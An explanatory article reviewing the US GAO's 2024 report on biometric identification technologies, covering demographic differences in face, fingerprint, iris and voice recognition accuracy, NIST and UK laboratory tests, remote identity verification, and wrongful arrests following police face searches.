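# The US Government Accountability Office's 2024 assessment of biometric identification technologies

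## What Congress asked GAO to study and how GAO did it

Biometric identification means recognizing people by physical or behavioral traits, such as a face, fingerprint, iris, or voice. Police use it to look for suspects, border agencies to check travelers, and benefit offices to confirm claimants' identities. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and evaluates federal programs for Congress. Its report *Biometric Identification Technologies*, issued on April 22, 2024, covers how accurately these technologies work for different groups of people and how their use affects historically disadvantaged groups.

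GAO found that the accuracy of biometric technologies in laboratory tests had improved, especially for face recognition, but that their performance in everyday use remained poorly understood. Its evidence about their effects on people was mostly examples from interviews.

### The mandate

Congress ordered the study in section 10226(c) of the Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act of 2022, which is codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. It gave GAO 18 months from August 9, 2022 to deliver "a detailed report" on the impact of biometric identification on "historically marginalized communities", including low-income communities and religious, racial and ethnic minorities. GAO published the report about ten weeks after the deadline. In the same section, Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, to research and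 test the technologies themselves, including for bias.

GAO examined how accurate the technologies are across populations. It also examined how, if at all, selected stakeholders think use of the technologies affects access to resources or levels of inequality, and what policymakers could do about the stakeholders' concerns.

The middle question is narrower than what Congress asked for. Congress wanted to know the impact, but GAO undertook to describe perspectives on the impact because its first reading of the documents found little discussion of data or metrics for measuring effects. GAO therefore asked people for their views.

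GAO also defined the communities more broadly than the law did, using the definition in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 document from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. That definition includes women, older people, people with disabilities, LGBTQI+ people and rural residents, as well as the groups Congress named.

### Papers and interviews

GAO did the work from October 2022 to April 2024. Working with a research librarian, it searched databases such as Scopus and identified 140 articles, conference papers, dissertations and working papers from January 2012 to March 2023. It also interviewed three academic researchers about accuracy, a small number for a field that covers faces, fingers, irises and voices. On the same topic, it interviewed officials from NIST and the Science and Technology Directorate of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), both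 of which test biometric systems. GAO ran no tests of its own and did not independently verify the claims in the documents.

To study the technologies' effects, GAO approached more than 185 potential stakeholders and interviewed 44 between April and September 2023. GAO took some of the names from responses to a 2021 White House request for information about biometrics. Interviewees included companies that sell the technology (Clearview AI, ID.me, iProov), civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and agencies that use biometrics, from the FBI to the Honolulu Police Department.

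GAO chose them to cover many communities, include both favorable and critical views, and concentrate on the uses most likely to affect people. This is a sensible way to collect a range of experiences, but not to estimate how common any of them is. If ten of the 44 mentioned false arrests, for example, that would not show how often false arrests happen. GAO states that the selection does not represent all viewpoints.

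GAO also gave fixed meanings to its counting words, and they differ from ordinary usage:

| Word in the report | Interviews, out of 44 | Share of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| "several" | 3 to 8 | 7–18% |
| "some" | 9 to 21 | 20–48% |
| "many" | 22 to 33 | 50–75% |
| "most" | 34 or more | 77% or more |

In GAO's report, "several stakeholders" may mean three, and "many" describes 23 of 44, even though that is a majority. A small count doesn't mean that everyone else disagreed, because the others may not have discussed the subject.

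GAO excluded DNA from the study because even rapid tests take one to two hours, which is too slow for immediate identification. It also excluded software that estimates a person's age or sex, or that tracks facial movement to recognize expressions. Such software analyzes a face without identifying the person, and GAO's findings on face recognition may not apply to it.

### An audit without recommendations

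GAO classifies the work as a performance audit. Government auditing standards therefore require enough appropriate evidence to give the findings a reasonable basis, and GAO states that it met them. This requirement is less demanding than it sounds for the part on effects, because the findings there are largely about what people told GAO. An interview is good evidence that a stakeholder holds a concern, but it doesn't establish whether the concern is right.

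The report makes no recommendations, which GAO directs to a particular recipient and later checks on. In September 2023, for example, GAO recommended that Customs and Border Protection and the FBI either introduce training requirements for staff who use face recognition services or evaluate the need for them. By February 2024, GAO noted, neither had introduced the requirements. The 2024 report instead offers five "key considerations" for policymakers, who in GAO's definition include Congress, federal agencies, state and local governments, academia, industry and international organizations, and no particular one of them is required to respond.

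GAO has long used the phrase "key considerations". In *Aviation Security*, Rhodes (2004), then GAO's chief technologist, gave a House subcommittee three for anyone planning a biometric system: decide how to use it, compare costs with benefits, and weigh the added security against privacy and convenience. That testimony drew on a 2002 GAO study formally labeled a "technology assessment". GAO's technology assessment team also produced the 2024 report, but the report doesn't have that label.

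### How matching works

Every biometric system starts with enrollment. A camera or scanner captures a person's face, finger or eye, and software extracts the distinctive features, encodes them as a mathematical representation called a template, and stores it. In the most accurate face recognition systems, an AI model encodes the features. When the person returns, the system captures a new sample and makes a new template from it.

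The two templates are almost never identical. Small changes in position, distance, pressure or surroundings alter the result each time, as Rhodes explained, so the software cannot look for an exact match as it would with a password. Instead, it calculates a similarity score, and the system declares a match if the score is above a set threshold. The system's owner picks the threshold "to implement a policy", according to *Face Recognition*, a talk by NIST scientist Grother (2026).

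Scores from different algorithms have no common unit. Grother showed the results of using several algorithms to compare photographs of John Lennon. One from Idemia gave a score of 6,803.72 and one from Paravision gave 0.4118, and both were strong matches. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score, but failed. GAO reports that some police agencies may search at an "80 percent match threshold" while developers often report performance at 95 percent. Such percentages mean little across different products, so one should instead compare the error rates that each threshold produces.

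Biometric systems compare samples in two ways. One-to-one matching checks a claim of identity against a single stored sample, as when a benefits website compares a selfie with the photo on a driver's license. One-to-many matching searches a whole database, called the gallery, without a claimed identity, looking for anyone who resembles the person in the image.

A search can also run without a threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of the closest faces, ranked by score, for a human to review. Grother calls this "investigation", as opposed to "lights out" identification, which is fully automated. The list fills up whether or not the right person is in the gallery, so the reviewer is the only protection against a wrong match.

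### Two errors and one threshold

A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two samples from the same person. Who is harmed depends on how the technology is used. A false negative can keep an honest claimant from using a benefits website, while a false positive in a police search can put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), a British study, measured this trade-off using photographs of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 3,500, the algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and returned nobody in searches for people outside it. Lowering the threshold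 to 2,010 produced a false candidate in 5 percent of searches for people outside the gallery, while raising it to 7,727 caused the algorithm to miss 5 percent of the people in it. The photographs were mostly good, with faces in focus and eyes open. The laboratory cautions that scores shift with image quality, so the threshold may need adjusting for other kinds of pictures.

The size of the gallery matters as much as the threshold. Take an illustrative case with round numbers. Suppose that a system has a false positive rate of one in a million per comparison. In one-to-one matching that is excellent, since a random impostor would get through about once in a million attempts. Now use the same system to search 12 million photos for someone who is not among them. The expected number of false candidates is

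12,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 12

and every one of the 12 is the wrong person. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula for the chance that such a search returns at least one false candidate: 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, where f is the false positive rate per comparison and N the number of photos. Here it comes to more than 99.999 percent.

Lowering the threshold until the rate is one in 100,000 would produce about 120 false candidates in the same search. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running comparison of one-to-one algorithms, reports false positives at thresholds that give an overall rate of three in 100,000, which would mean about 360 false candidates in this search. Reducing the chance of even one false candidate to 1 percent would require a rate of roughly one in 1.2 billion per comparison, and a threshold that strict would miss more of the people who are in the gallery.

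The arithmetic assumes that a search is a series of separate one-to-one comparisons. NIST notes that most search algorithms work this way but that a significant minority do not, and that some of those keep false positives steady as the gallery grows. Measuring false positives for these algorithms requires testing actual searches.

A single rate also hides differences between groups. NIST's fuller version of the formula multiplies the size of each demographic group in the gallery by the rate at which its members falsely match the person in the search photo, then adds up the results. The number of false positives a group experiences therefore depends on the algorithm, how many of the group's members are in the gallery, and how often police or others search for people like them. An algorithm with identical error rates for everyone could still produce more false positives for a group that is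 searched for more often.

### Three kinds of test

GAO distinguishes three kinds of test, and how much a published error rate reveals about a working system depends on which kind produced it. A technology test examines one component, usually the matching algorithm, on stored images in a laboratory. NIST runs such tests on face recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily. A scenario test puts volunteers through a whole system, including the camera, in conditions that imitate real use. DHS holds a scenario test every year on a set problem. In 2021, the problem was identifying a diverse group of people, some of them wearing face masks. An operational test measures the whole system where an agency uses it, on the people who pass through.

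Each type of test can reveal errors that the previous one could not. A technology test uses stored images, so it cannot show that a camera fails to photograph some people properly. A scenario test can, but its subjects are volunteers. Only an operational test combines the actual gallery, the actual photos and the officer who reviews the candidates. The National Physical Laboratory describes its aim as assessing the algorithm "in an operational setting", but it ran a technology test and excluded the officers' review of candidates.

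Results from operational tests are also the hardest to break down by group. GAO reports that tests at airport checkpoints typically don't record travelers' race, ethnicity, religion or income, partly because travelers might not want to give that information.

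## Controlled tests of accuracy across demographic groups

GAO relies mainly on NIST's technology tests to argue that face recognition has improved. In 2014, the best algorithms failed to find the right person in 4.1 percent of searches of a gallery of 12 million people. That rate fell to 0.23 percent by 2018, and NIST reported about 0.1 percent in February 2020.

The last figure slightly overstates accuracy because it applies to good portrait photos and is a "rank one" rate, which counts a search as successful if the right person heads the list of candidates, however low the score. NIST found that for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often came first but with a score too low to distinguish from a false match, so a human had to decide. Some other algorithms also do much worse. One NEC algorithm prepared templates much faster than another but missed twenty times as many people,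 according to NIST (2020).

Later miss rates look similar to the 0.1 percent of 2020. Idemia's algorithm had a miss rate of 0.12 percent in the 12-million mugshot test in February 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. NEC's had a miss rate of 0.15 percent in July 2024, at a threshold so strict that only one in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery returned anyone, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). It is harder for a correct match to meet that threshold than to come first on a list, so NEC's result may well be better than the 2020 figure. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in the 12-million search and had cut its errors in NIST's visa-and-border test by more than 40 percent since its 2025 submission.

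### NIST's 2019 study

All these rates are averages, which can hide large differences between groups. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers for such differences, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: mugshots, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photos, and pictures of travelers at the border. Only the mugshots were labeled by race. For the other collections, the study used country of birth as a proxy for race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

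For each algorithm, the study used the same threshold for everyone, as nearly all working systems do. Many academic studies instead compare groups' false negatives at equal false positive rates. This in effect gives each group its own threshold and hides any difference in false positives.

With fixed thresholds, false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. In the immigration portraits, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among those born in Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates.

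Several algorithms developed in China were exceptions. They had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. In one-to-many searches, NIST found more false positives for African American women, but a few algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups. One of these, from NEC, was on many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested, so equal treatment didn't require lower accuracy.

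Grother and colleagues also objected to how people cited earlier research. Two well-known studies had found high error rates on Black women, but they tested software that labels a face as male or female, not face recognition. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) points out that media coverage generally ignored this difference.

### False negatives and false positives

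GAO reports that among the best systems, false negative rates now vary very little between demographic groups in laboratory tests, while differences in false positive rates have shrunk but remain.

NIST's summary measure divides the error rate of the worst-off group by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, so a score of 1 means parity. In the 2022 results described in Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, almost all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for false negatives, but from just over 6 to more than 300 for false positives. The company Corsight claimed leadership in reducing bias after scoring 1.01 for false negatives and 20.63 for false positives, although the second score means that its worst-off group had a false positive rate about 21 times the average.

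NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a slide deck updated in December 2025, gives one algorithm's results by age, sex and country. The algorithm, innovatrics_011, ran at a threshold of 30.703735, which NIST set for a nominal false positive rate of three in 100,000. At that threshold, it falsely matched:

- two Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons
- two Kenyan women aged 20 or under about once in 200
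- two Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72

The last rate is about 220 times the first. If this system controlled access to benefit accounts, a Nigerian woman over 65 trying to pass as another woman in the same group would succeed about once in 72 attempts.

Differences can be as large in one-to-many searches. NIST built a gallery of about 350,000 people and set thresholds so that 0.2 percent of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery returned a false candidate. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or about 40 percent of searches. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so searches for East Asian women had more chances of a false match, but that explains only about a threefold difference.

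The ranking of demographic groups by accuracy can also change between one-to-one and one-to-many matching. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023), which FBI officials recommended to GAO, measured how well software separates true matches from false ones. The software did worst on white women in one-to-one comparisons and on Black women in one-to-many searches. It did best on Black men in both. A buyer therefore can't assume that one-to-one results will apply to a search system.

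### What causes the differences

GAO lists image quality, skin tone, gender, face coverings and unrepresentative training data as factors in unequal accuracy, though they don't all produce the same kind of error.

Poor photography mainly causes false negatives, because it makes two pictures of the same person look less alike. NIST lists underexposed dark skin, overexposed fair skin, and a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or very short people as examples. The 2019 results fit this explanation. In mugshots, which police take with a setup standardized to work for all races, Black people had the lowest false negative rates. In border photos, which are taken more hastily, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher false negative rates than others. Grother and colleagues caution that the mugshot result might instead reflect how much time had passed between photos.

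DHS studied image capture with complete commercial systems in 2018. Its testers measured the time each transaction took and the similarity score for two images of the same person. These measurements can reveal slow transactions and false negatives, but not false positives.

Skin tone itself explains the differences in accuracy less well than exposure does. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes an earlier experiment suggesting that darker skin was not the main cause of lower accuracy for African Americans. It also describes a study in which accuracy fell with darker skin but rose again for the darkest tone, which is hard to explain by dark skin alone.

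Hairstyle, makeup and face shape can explain both false matches and missed matches in women. According to the literature GAO reviewed, they reduce the share of the picture that shows the face, so the software has less of the face to compare. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* found that, among white, African American and Asian people alike, an algorithm called ArcFace gave higher similarity scores to pictures of two different women than to pictures of two different men, and lower scores to two pictures of the same woman than to two of the same man. Raising the match threshold would therefore reduce false matches in women but increase missed matches, and lowering it would do the reverse.

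False positives occur even in pristine photos, and NIST attributes them primarily to anatomical similarity. People with common ancestry share some facial features, and NIST's one-to-many tests produced false matches within a group perhaps 10 to 100 times as often as between groups.

Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, however, because algorithms from China don't have the same difficulty telling East Asian faces apart. More likely, people in every population resemble one another, and an algorithm learns to tell them apart only if its developer trains it on enough of their faces. GAO's emphasis on training data is therefore most convincing for false positives. Even there the evidence is indirect, since NIST tested the algorithms as submitted and never retrained one on different faces.

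Developers have also had less reason to reduce false positives. Grother and colleagues observed that companies entering NIST's tests mainly want to lower their overall false negative rate. A researcher told GAO that most research money comes from the private sector, which cares more about overall accuracy than about differences between groups.

Some critics fault NIST for testing on photos that are better than those in real use. NIST concedes that it doesn't have images with every possible defect, but replies that false positive rates differ between groups even when the photos are good. This is a reason to doubt that better cameras would solve the problem. It doesn't settle the effect of bad photos, which NIST thinks may widen or narrow the differences depending on the algorithm.

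### Fingerprints, irises and voices

There is much less evidence on other biometrics. GAO reports that fingerprints are harder to capture from older people, whose skin loses elasticity and sags, from manual workers, whose work wears down their ridges, and from women, who generally have finer ridges. These difficulties would mostly cause false negatives.

Fingerprint studies agree more about age than about sex. The survey *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020) cites several papers that report poorer prints from elderly people. Two papers in the survey tested men and women. Both found that men gave clearer prints, but one found that the software matched men better and the other found that it matched women better. *On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition* (2022) compared Black and white men and women in one-to-many searches. One matcher, DeepPrint, showed statistically significant differences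 between every pair of groups except Black women and Black men. Another, Verifinger, showed them only in comparisons that included white women, a pattern that sex alone can't explain.

NIST relaunched its one-to-many fingerprint test in September 2025 after a 13-year gap. Idemia missed 0.03 percent of people in one part of the test, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale in latest NIST*. But NIST's June 2026 report on an NEC algorithm, *Friction Ridge Image and Features (FRIF) Technology Evaluation (TE)*, has no section on demographic groups.

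For iris recognition, GAO relies on a 2018 NIST evaluation. Algorithms tended to perform best on white people and worst on Asian people, and the most accurate ones did slightly better on lighter eyes. But the samples came from various environments over several years, and eye color correlates with many other traits, so NIST could not rule out that something other than race or eye color caused the differences. It called for more research before anyone drew firm conclusions.

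GAO's evidence on voices is weaker still. GAO cites two studies as showing that software that identifies speakers works less well for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. One, by Chen and colleagues (2022), is about voice biometrics. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, by Koenecke and colleagues (2020), is about software that turns speech into text. Errors in that task are not evidence about speaker recognition, which identifies people by comparing their voices with stored templates. A Secret Service official told GAO that research is lacking on how much the accuracy of voice recognition drops for different populations.

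### Tests of whole systems

DHS tested complete face recognition systems on people wearing masks. The median system identified about 77 percent of them and the best identified 96 percent. GAO reports these results for all volunteers combined, so they don't show whether masks affected some groups more than others. But the gap between systems suggests that the choice of system could matter a great deal to people who cover their faces, such as women who wear a niqab.

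The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government sign-in service Login.gov, was still recruiting for a much larger scenario test when GAO published its report. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 3,991 people. Each person used a phone to photograph an identity document and take a selfie for each of five commercial products, which the study gives code names. The researchers counted how often each product rejected a genuine person.

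| Product | Rejected overall | Range counted as equitable | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (rejected less) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black; darkest skin tones (both rejected more) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

The study describes two products, Marmot and Badger, as equitable. Like them, Hedgehog had no group outside its range, but only because it performed poorly for every group.

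To calculate the range for Dingo, the researchers drew a new random sample from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recorded the largest change in any group's rejection rate from its original value. They did this 1,000 times and set the margin at 5.5 percentage points, the value that 97.5 percent of those changes stayed below. Applying that margin to either side of Dingo's overall rate of 15.8 percent gives a range of 10.3 to 21.3 percent. Black participants and those with the darkest skin had rejection rates above 21.3 percent, so the researchers called Dingo inequitable.

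The method guards against false alarms, which are likely when many groups are compared, but it can miss real differences. A single margin applies to every group, and small groups make it wider because their rates vary more from sample to sample. Only 576 participants were in the darkest skin category. Marmot could have rejected 7 percent of one group and 14 percent of another and still have counted as equitable.

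Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all came close to their upper limits for the darkest skin tones. With Dingo, that makes four of the five products. The same people tested all four, so the findings are not independent, but the pattern is more worrying than the result for the one product the study flagged.

A rejection could also come from the document check, the photo quality check or the test for a live person, so the results don't show that face matching was at fault. The true rates may be higher, since the study left out people who gave up before finishing all five products. Fatima and colleagues defend even the 10 percent error rate by pointing out that the alternatives are less convenient, like going to an office, or easier to cheat, like giving a Social Security number. These results were preliminary, and Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification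 tech* (2024) reported that GSA expected to publish a final, peer-reviewed report in 2025 analyzing every step in the process.

### What controlled tests leave out

GSA's published results do not include false positives, in which a product accepts an impostor, although NIST found the largest differences between groups in these errors. NIST's 2019 study measured false positives but used no images from the internet or surveillance cameras. It also did not test the people who review candidate matches, though it noted evidence that they often perform poorly and that their accuracy can depend on both their own race and sex and those of the person in the photo.

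Controlled tests include very few people from some groups. DHS officials told GAO that even a test with nearly 1,000 volunteers may include too few members of a small minority to support strong conclusions. Some people decline to take part because of their religion or because they distrust whoever is collecting the data. The White House science office wanted more research on transgender and non-binary people, and noted that systems may fail to recognize some people with disabilities.

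*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* points out that comparing false positives between groups in real use requires knowing how often agencies search for members of each group who aren't in the gallery. That information has to come from the agencies, because laboratory tests can't determine whom the police will search for.

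## Evidence from systems in use: interviews, police searches and arrests

Agencies have published very little of that information, and even when they test systems in use, they rarely record people's race. Staff could guess it from photographs, but a DHS official told GAO that such labels are subjective and could bias the data. Volunteers at a test site can state their race, but a single site draws on the local population. DHS held its 2023 test in San Diego to attract a more diverse group.

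Private funders have shown little interest in closing this gap, and some communities avoid taking part in tests, partly because they distrust the police. Tests may therefore provide the least information about the people with the most reason to fear the technology.

Companies and agencies also withhold their results. Of the 35 stakeholders who discussed the subject, 24 said that users of the technology don't tell the public how well it works for different populations. One academic institution asked a vendor for the pass rates of people applying for public benefits but didn't get them.

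### Benefits and barriers

Nearly all the examples stakeholders gave GAO were about face recognition. Several stakeholders said face, fingerprint and voice recognition could give people with disabilities more independence. A research organization warned that some disabled people can't hold their head or finger still long enough to be scanned. A state agency and an industry group said paying for school lunches by fingerprint hides which children get them free.

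The most concrete benefit claimed is in proving identity online. An industry association told GAO that one biometric service verifies 80 percent of people, while other methods, such as questions about credit history, verify 60 to 67 percent. A vendor found that residents of Puerto Rico were much more successful at accessing their tax records with biometrics than with credit questions. Industry stakeholders complained that critics compare the technology with perfection instead of with these older methods.

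That is a fair objection, but a success rate doesn't measure accuracy. A service that approved every applicant, including fraudsters, would have a 100 percent success rate.

An organization that helps people claim unemployment insurance told GAO that an estimated 20 percent of applicants could not verify their identity, which is equivalent to an 80 percent success rate. Neither figure separates honest claimants from fraudsters, who were numerous during the COVID-19 pandemic. One state received more applications than it had residents, and GAO has estimated pandemic unemployment fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion. State agencies often couldn't tell whether someone who dropped out was a fraudster who had been stopped or an eligible person who gave up.

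One state agency did compare groups. Black applicants, American Indians and Alaska Natives, and native Spanish speakers were less likely than others to complete their applications. It is tempting to blame biased matching, but an application can fail before the software compares any faces:

- **Documents:** in another state, a vendor did not at first accept tribal IDs.
- **Internet access:** rural and low-income applicants may lack the broadband they need to send a selfie.
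- **Language:** people who failed the selfie check could show their documents to a representative by video, but they faced long waits, and few representatives spoke languages other than English.

Two state agencies said that trouble using the technology, not necessarily its accuracy, may have caused the effects they saw. More accurate matching would not remove that trouble, but it might still help some applicants, since one product in the General Services Administration's study rejected Black participants more often.

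The border app CBP One had similar problems. Migrants, including asylum seekers, could use it to book an appointment at the southern border, but they had to submit a photo, which the app checked for signs of a live person. Two stakeholders said this step may work less well for people with darker skin. One organization that helps migrants installed construction or photo-shoot lights to get usable pictures. That points to a problem with image capture, and DHS officials told GAO that in their own scenario tests, capture causes more errors than matching. The app also required a smartphone and was available in only a few languages.

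Stakeholders gave GAO more negative examples than positive ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, one of the 44 interviewees, took this to mean that the harms outnumber the benefits. GAO's evidence can't support that conclusion, because GAO chose whom to interview and counted examples rather than the people affected. A single example may involve one wrongful arrest or thousands of delayed benefit claims. People who verify their identity without trouble also have little reason to contact an advocacy group. Examples about public benefits were mixed, while those about policing and borders were mostly negative.

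### Police searches in Britain

FBI officials told GAO that recent research showed progress. One study they cited was NPL (2023), in which the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested NEC's NeoFace software for London's Metropolitan Police. In December 2025, the British government published NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which used the same volunteers' photographs to test a different product, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5. Police forces across the UK use that version to search the Police National Database. Cognitec released it in 2020 and has updated the software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

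The 2025 test was only partly realistic. It used the version of the software that police use and a gallery of about 180,000 real custody photos. But the people searched for were the 401 volunteers from the Idemia test, mostly actors and extras, with the same good photos, and no officers reviewed the candidates. NPL also balanced the gallery by sex and ethnicity, although no police database is balanced that way. The real database is about 100 times larger, with some 19 million images.

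The table shows how often the software found the right person and how often a search for someone outside the gallery returned a false candidate.

| Threshold | Right person found | False candidate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
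| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black subjects is more than 100 times the rate for white subjects. The ratio is uncertain because the white rate is so low that its standard error is as large as the rate itself, but the difference is statistically significant. The rate for Black men was 0.4 percent, so nearly all the false candidates for Black subjects came from searches for women.

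At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no false candidates, but it found 98 percent of Asian subjects, 91 percent of white subjects and 87 percent of Black subjects. In a police search, such misses mostly leave suspects unidentified.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to say which threshold the police use, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the software returns the right person in over 99 percent of searches at the operational setting. NPL measured 97.4 percent at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0 percent at 0.80, so the setting was probably about 0.80 or lower, where results differ widely between groups.

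Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and their council ordered a higher threshold for potential matches. The council reversed the decision a month later, after police forces complained that they were losing leads. Wilding and Boffey report from the council's documents that the share of searches returning potential matches had fallen from 56 to 14 percent.

Nobody has said how many of the lost matches were correct. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only about 7 percentage points, but the photos were good. Security camera stills score lower, so a strict threshold would discard more correct matches along with the false ones. The forces may well have lost real leads, but the innocent people who no longer appeared in the results still benefited.

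Scottish figures show that real searches can produce matches far less often than laboratory tests. Police Scotland searched 3,813 images against the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes the 2 percent match rate to bad images, including many custody photos. Some of the people searched for were probably not in the database, so the match rate does not measure the software's accuracy.

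Few people outside the police and the Home Office knew about the bias. The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024 and its ministers knew by October, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late 2025, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

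The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and planned operational tests for early 2026. In NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), this algorithm made no errors at a threshold of 3,500. Until the change, the Home Office was relying on a trained user and an investigator, who must both check every potential match and look for other evidence before acting.

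Police inspectors found in November 2026 that this safeguard doesn't always work. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence, and some did too little to corroborate it, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Users also searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several people. The inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

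### Equal error rates, unequal exposure

Even with unbiased software, the harm would be unequal because communities where agencies use biometrics more often would still experience more errors, as a researcher pointed out to GAO.

Take two groups of 100,000 people, and suppose that 2 percent of searches wrongly return someone from the same group as the suspect. Police run 500 searches a year for suspects from one group and 2,500 for suspects from the other. The expected numbers of false candidates are

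500 × 0.02 = 10 and 2,500 × 0.02 = 50

so a member of the second group is five times as likely to become one.

NPL made a related calculation using its actual error rates, which differed between groups. At a threshold of 0.70, if police searched equally often for each group, Black women would make up 37 percent of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4 percent. If searches instead followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, Black women would make up 9 percent and white men 29 percent. NPL concluded that whom the police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

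The second calculation still shows bias. White men account for about 69 percent of the arrests that NPL used but 29 percent of the false candidates. Black women account for about 1 percent of the arrests and 9 percent of the false candidates.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Wilding and Boffey found that British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. But nobody knows how many people police have questioned by mistake. In the United States, GAO counted at least six wrongful arrests in press reports since 2019, all of African Americans.

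In April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) listed fourteen. Most were Black, but several were white, including Kimberlee Williams from Oklahoma. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, name another man, Jalil Richardson, which brings the total to at least fifteen. The ACLU's list already includes Robert Dillon, who sued police in Florida.

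The rise from six to fifteen doesn't mean that wrongful arrests have become more common. Nine of the ACLU's fourteen happened before GAO published its report, so GAO's count left out at least three. Williams's arrest, in June 2021, also came before the report.

Williams's case shows why such errors can stay hidden. A woman had impersonated customers at Maryland banks, and a bank investigator emailed her picture to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told one county's police that face recognition had identified Williams, but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her. Detectives compared the photos, thought the women looked alike, and didn't check whether Williams had been in Maryland. According to Yu and Wessler, police also concealed the face search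 from the court when they applied for a warrant. Williams spent six months in jail.

No one can calculate a rate of wrongful arrests from these cases, because no one knows how many arrests followed face searches or how many of those were wrongful, including the ones that never became public. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine noted this lack of data in 2024. GAO thinks the known cases are probably a small percentage of arrests involving face recognition. Missing data also prevents a comparison by race. Most of the known victims are Black, but nobody has counted how often police run face searches for Black suspects.

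A vendor told GAO that proper procedure and a thorough investigation could have prevented the false arrests. Several cases support this. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man New York police were looking for. But the people responsible for checking the software's matches often saw a face that did look like the suspect's.

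### How witnesses and reviewers handle lookalikes

At least seven of the fourteen arrests the ACLU lists followed a photo lineup that included the person the software had picked. A witness's choice of that person may not be independent confirmation, because the software also selects for resemblance. A larger gallery is more likely to contain a close lookalike.

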